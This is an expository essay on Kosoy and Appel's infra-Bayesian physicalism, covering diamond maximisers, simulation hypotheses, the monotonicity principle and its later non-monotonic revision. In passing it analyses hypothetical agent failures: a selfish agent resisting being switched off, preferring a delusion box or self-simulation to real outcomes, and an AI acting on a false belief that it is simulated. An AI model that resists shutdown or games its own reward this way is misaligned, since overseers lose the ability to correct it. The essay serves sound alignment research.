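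A diamond maximiser needs a goal about other programs. Its designers choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond, such as a theory of classical atoms, and write a program that simulates that theory. The agent then wants the universe to run this program through histories with a lot of diamond. If the real world turns out to consist of quantum fields, the agent only has to ask whether the fields carry out the atomic calculation, whereas de Blanc's agent had to translate its goal into the new model. The fields presumably do carry it out wherever they behave like classical atoms, so the agent can go on valuing real diamonds. AIXI-atomic, by contrast, decided that it lived inside a giant computer made of atoms.

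Kosoy and Appel worked out this method in detail for cellular automata such as the Game of Life. They expect it to extend to diamonds but don't know how to apply it to a theory of physics that involves chance.

The drawback is that the agent can't tell a thing from a simulation of it. Filan asked about two worlds, one that runs on quantum mechanics and contains a simulation of classical physics, and one that runs on classical physics and contains a simulation of quantum mechanics. Kosoy agreed that the agent can't prefer one to the other. She added that some people may find this liberating, because they no longer have to ask whether they live in a simulation.

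This is a drawback for a designer who wants real diamonds. Suppose the agent could either mine 10 diamonds or program a computer to simulate a store-room with 1,000, in a world that otherwise contains none. If the simulation follows the chosen theory of physics from the start, the universe runs a history with 1,000 diamonds. Kosoy and Appel's definition for cellular automata counts the best history that the universe runs, so the agent would simulate diamonds rather than mine them, even if it had the right bridge and the right theory of physics.

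### Anvils, towels and simulations

Kosoy and Appel introduce infra-Bayesian physicalism as a solution to several problems with Cartesian agents. How well it works depends on the problem and on the agent's goal.

An anvil falling on the agent is the easiest case. After the impact, the world is the same whatever *G* would have returned on later histories, so the universe no longer runs *G* on them. Like the Cai with parts, the agent can predict this without an extra rule about death. A selfish agent then counts the rest of its life as the worst possible one, so it avoids the anvil.

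This answers Yudkowsky's problem if the agent already knows that anvils crush chips, but it doesn't help an agent learn that safely. Kosoy later wrote that agents can't in general learn which physical universe they are in, because some experiments are traps, and she turned to how they might learn facts about programs instead. The solution also has a side effect that designers may not want, since a selfish agent that ranks death below everything else will resist being switched off.

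The results for sensors are more mixed. Kosoy's example is a towel over the camera, which turns every pixel black. This is a simple event in AIXI's data, so the hypothesis "ordinary physics until all the pixels go black, and then a different fine-structure constant" is only slightly longer than ordinary physics. AIXI therefore can't be sure that covering the camera won't change the laws of nature. In a physicalist hypothesis, a camera is a complicated arrangement of atoms with no special importance, so a law that mentions it takes many more bits to specify.

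Kosoy and Appel estimate that the shortest hypothesis of this sort needs about as many extra bits as the agent's source code contains, so the defence is strong only if the program is long. The defence also conflicts with the earlier proposal to let hypotheses refer to the agent's code in a few bits, because the towel hypothesis would then need only a few extra bits again.

The delusion box concerns what the agent wants, unlike the towel, which concerns what it believes. A diamond maximiser that understands its camera gains nothing from editing the feed, because a picture of diamonds doesn't carry out the calculation that a diamond does. A selfish agent wants the delusion box as much as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker does. It may not even need the box, because it cares only about its best-off copy. It could simulate its own life from the beginning to the present, continue the simulation into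 an endless bath, and not care what happened to the original.

Kosoy and Appel say that attacks by distant beings who run simulations are still possible, but that the simulation is no longer overwhelmingly more probable than the truth. Some of their defenders claim more than this. The earlier invented figures show why the simulation loses its advantage. The true program needed 1,000 bits for our laws and 200 for the agent's address, so it was less probable than the beings' program, which needed 1,100. A physicalist agent looks for its own program, so neither hypothesis has to include an address. The true program therefore shrinks to 1,000 bits. The beings' program sheds only the 20 bits that specified their chosen place, which leaves it at 1,080 bits and makes the truth 2⁸⁰ times as probable.

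These numbers depend on how many bits the beings need to guess our laws. If they needed 900 instead of 1,000, their hypothesis would total 980 bits and be favored by about a million to one. A hypothesis in which the beings simulated everything instead of guessing would do worse than its bit total suggests, because the agent in their universe would receive every possible percept and take every path whatever it chose. The hypothesis would therefore barely affect the agent's decisions.

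Kosoy also hopes to prove a theorem about agreement. An AI with a Cartesian prior may conclude that it is in a simulation while its user, who has seen the same evidence, doesn't. She told Filan that this can happen because each starts from a prior centred on itself. She conjectured that two physicalists in the same universe would not have this reason to differ, so an AI would believe in the simulation only if its user should too.

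Xia, the imaginary defender of AIXI, argued that AIXI would discover this style of reasoning on its own if the reasoning led to better predictions. Kosoy and Appel reply that a physicalist hypothesis has to mention the agent's source code. AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no finite source code. An intelligent computable agent may have long source code, which would give the hypothesis very little initial weight. However, Kosoy allowed in the interview that a Cartesian agent with access to a computer might find a short version of itself to run on it, and use that version to state the hypothesis.

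### The monotonicity principle

Whatever the agent cares about, its loss function must never assign a higher loss because the universe runs more programs. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle, and Kosoy described it to Filan as the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework.

It follows because the agent can never be certain that a program isn't running, and it judges every policy by the worst case. Suppose a program *S* simulates a person in pain, and the robot assigns a loss of 1 if *S* runs and 0 if it doesn't. A computer in the room is running *S*, and switching the computer off adds a loss of 0.01. If the robot leaves it on, the loss is 1. If the robot switches it off, *S* might still be running somewhere in the fine detail of the world, so the worst-case loss is 1.01, and the robot therefore leaves the computer on.

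A program *H* that simulates a happy person causes no such difficulty. The robot assigns a loss of 1 if *H* doesn't run and 0 if it does. Until the robot starts *H*, the worst-case loss is 1. Once it has started *H* and the screen depends on what *H* returns, *H* is certainly running and the loss is 0. The robot can therefore work to make programs run but never to prevent them from running, so it can be indifferent to *S* but not averse to it.

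For a selfish agent with two possible experiences, a red room and a green room, the monotonicity principle ranks having both highest and having neither lowest. Having an experience can never be worse than having none, and an extra copy of the agent can never make things worse. For an agent that cares about the world at large, the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome.

Kosoy grants that people don't seem to be like this, since they can imagine worlds that they would call worse than nothing. She and Appel list four possible responses, beginning with the one they find most plausible:

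- People aren't perfect physicalists. They evolved without needing to be, and they took centuries to stop treating human minds as special, so a theory of human preferences may have to describe Cartesian agents in a physical universe.
- The formalism is wrong somewhere.
- Nobody can be sure what follows death. An agent that prefers death to some experiences may really be expressing a belief that death leads to something else.
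- The principle is right, and we should accept what follows from it.

The third response seems strained, because someone who would prefer that a suffering person not be created isn't obviously predicting anything about that person's afterlife. The fourth would require people to give up a very common moral judgement to save mathematics that has produced few results so far.

Kosoy and Appel also consider how much damage an AI would do if it learned its user's preferences and then had to fit them to the principle. They expect little in most cases. The AI would choose wrongly between the end of everything and a future worse than that, but it would face that choice only if something else had already gone badly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, because the terrible ones wouldn't count against it. The one reason they could see for doing this is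 that an AI serving several people with conflicting wishes might give each of them a separate world, and Alice's world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities.

David Matolcsi, who reviewed infra-Bayesianism in 2023, took the principle more seriously. He argued that the problem comes from infra-Bayesianism in general rather than from its physicalist part. An infra-Bayesian agent behaves as though a malevolent deity, whom the theory's inventors call Murphy, controlled whatever the agent is ignorant about. With some extra assumptions that Matolcsi considers reasonable, such an agent also acts as though no event had negative value, which he counted as a significant flaw in the whole approach. If the agent can never rule out that a bad event is happening out of sight, it acts as though Murphy has already caused the event and nothing it does can prevent it. The argument depends on how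 much the agent leaves to Murphy, so a version of the theory in which the agent is less ignorant might avoid the problem.

### Dropping the principle

Kosoy has since proposed a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle, and Marcus Ogren published a non-monotonic version in April 2025. In Kosoy's version, the agent starts with a hypothesis about what programs output and which of them run, instead of deriving one from physical states with the bridge transform. In the original theory, applying the transform again had to leave such a hypothesis unchanged. Kosoy requires only that the result contain the hypothesis.

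Roughly, the weaker condition has two parts. If the output of one program determines whether a second program runs, the first must run too. If two programs are logically equivalent, the universe runs both or neither. A belief can satisfy both parts and still rule out that some program is running, so the agent can prefer that that program not run.

Kosoy builds such beliefs from a theory of physics using what she calls a conservative bridge transform. It treats a program as idle unless the hypothesis implies that the program must be running. In the example with one register, a program that the register doesn't depend on now counts as definitely not running. The robot can switch off the computer that runs *S* and count the loss as 0, so switching it off is worth the penalty of 0.01.

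The conservative transform loses the feature that led to the principle in the first place. Under the original transform, a finer description of the world could only add to what the agent knew about which programs were running. Now a finer description can contradict what the agent had concluded. For example, the agent may conclude that a program isn't running when the world is described in terms of keys and screens, then find that it is running when the world is described in terms of transistors. When Kosoy and Appel first considered a cruder repair of this kind, they expected it to interfere with learning.

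Kosoy still thinks the old principle expresses something true about evidence. An agent can learn that a program is running by finding a part of the world that depends on it, but no observation can show that a program isn't running anywhere. A robot that switches off *S* and records a loss of 0 is relying on its prior, much like a person who assumes that rocks don't suffer.

### What Kosoy and Appel have proved

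The proofs concern the mathematics of the transform more than the behaviour of agents. Besides the result about the register, Kosoy and Appel show that the transform always exists, and that a more informative hypothesis gives more information about which programs run. They also show that a selfish physicalist has the same expected loss as an ordinary Cartesian agent if a sharp boundary separates the agent from its environment and nobody simulates the agent elsewhere.

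Kosoy told Filan that they hadn't proved any bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns, but she expected simple ones to hold. For instance, if an easy and harmless experiment reveals which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. How much computing the agent needs depends on its prior, and with a prior like Solomonoff's, the agent is as uncomputable as AIXI. The 2021 theory also covers only finite sets of programs and states. A year later, Kosoy reported little progress on its open problems, though she had found no new faults in the theory.

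Kosoy has also tried the theory on quantum mechanics, where physicists disagree about what exists between measurements. In her construction, every measurable quantity has a definite value, and each value on its own follows the usual probabilities. The agent knows nothing about how the values are correlated, and the worst case is the one in which the universe runs as few programs as possible. She believes that this reproduces the standard predictions without many worlds, but when she described it to Filan she had worked out only some simple cases in detail.

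Kosoy now prefers the name Formal Computational Realism, partly because she thinks the theory conflicts with physicalism as philosophers understand it. On her view, a theory of physics has meaning only in combination with beliefs about what programs return.

Kosoy's doubts about whether people are physicalists have led her to a design that restores part of the bridge hypothesis. A "transcartesian" agent gives special status to its user but not to itself. Each of its hypotheses must include a map from physical states to the user's actions and percepts, and its goal can be any function of those actions and percepts, so the monotonicity principle doesn't apply to it. The map is a bridge rule, and its description length counts against the hypothesis. The agent can therefore come to believe in a simulation for the same reason that a Cartesian agent would. Kosoy doesn't regard this as a failure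 of alignment, because the user ought to find the simulation equally convincing. That may not reassure the user, since the agent could act on the belief when it is false.
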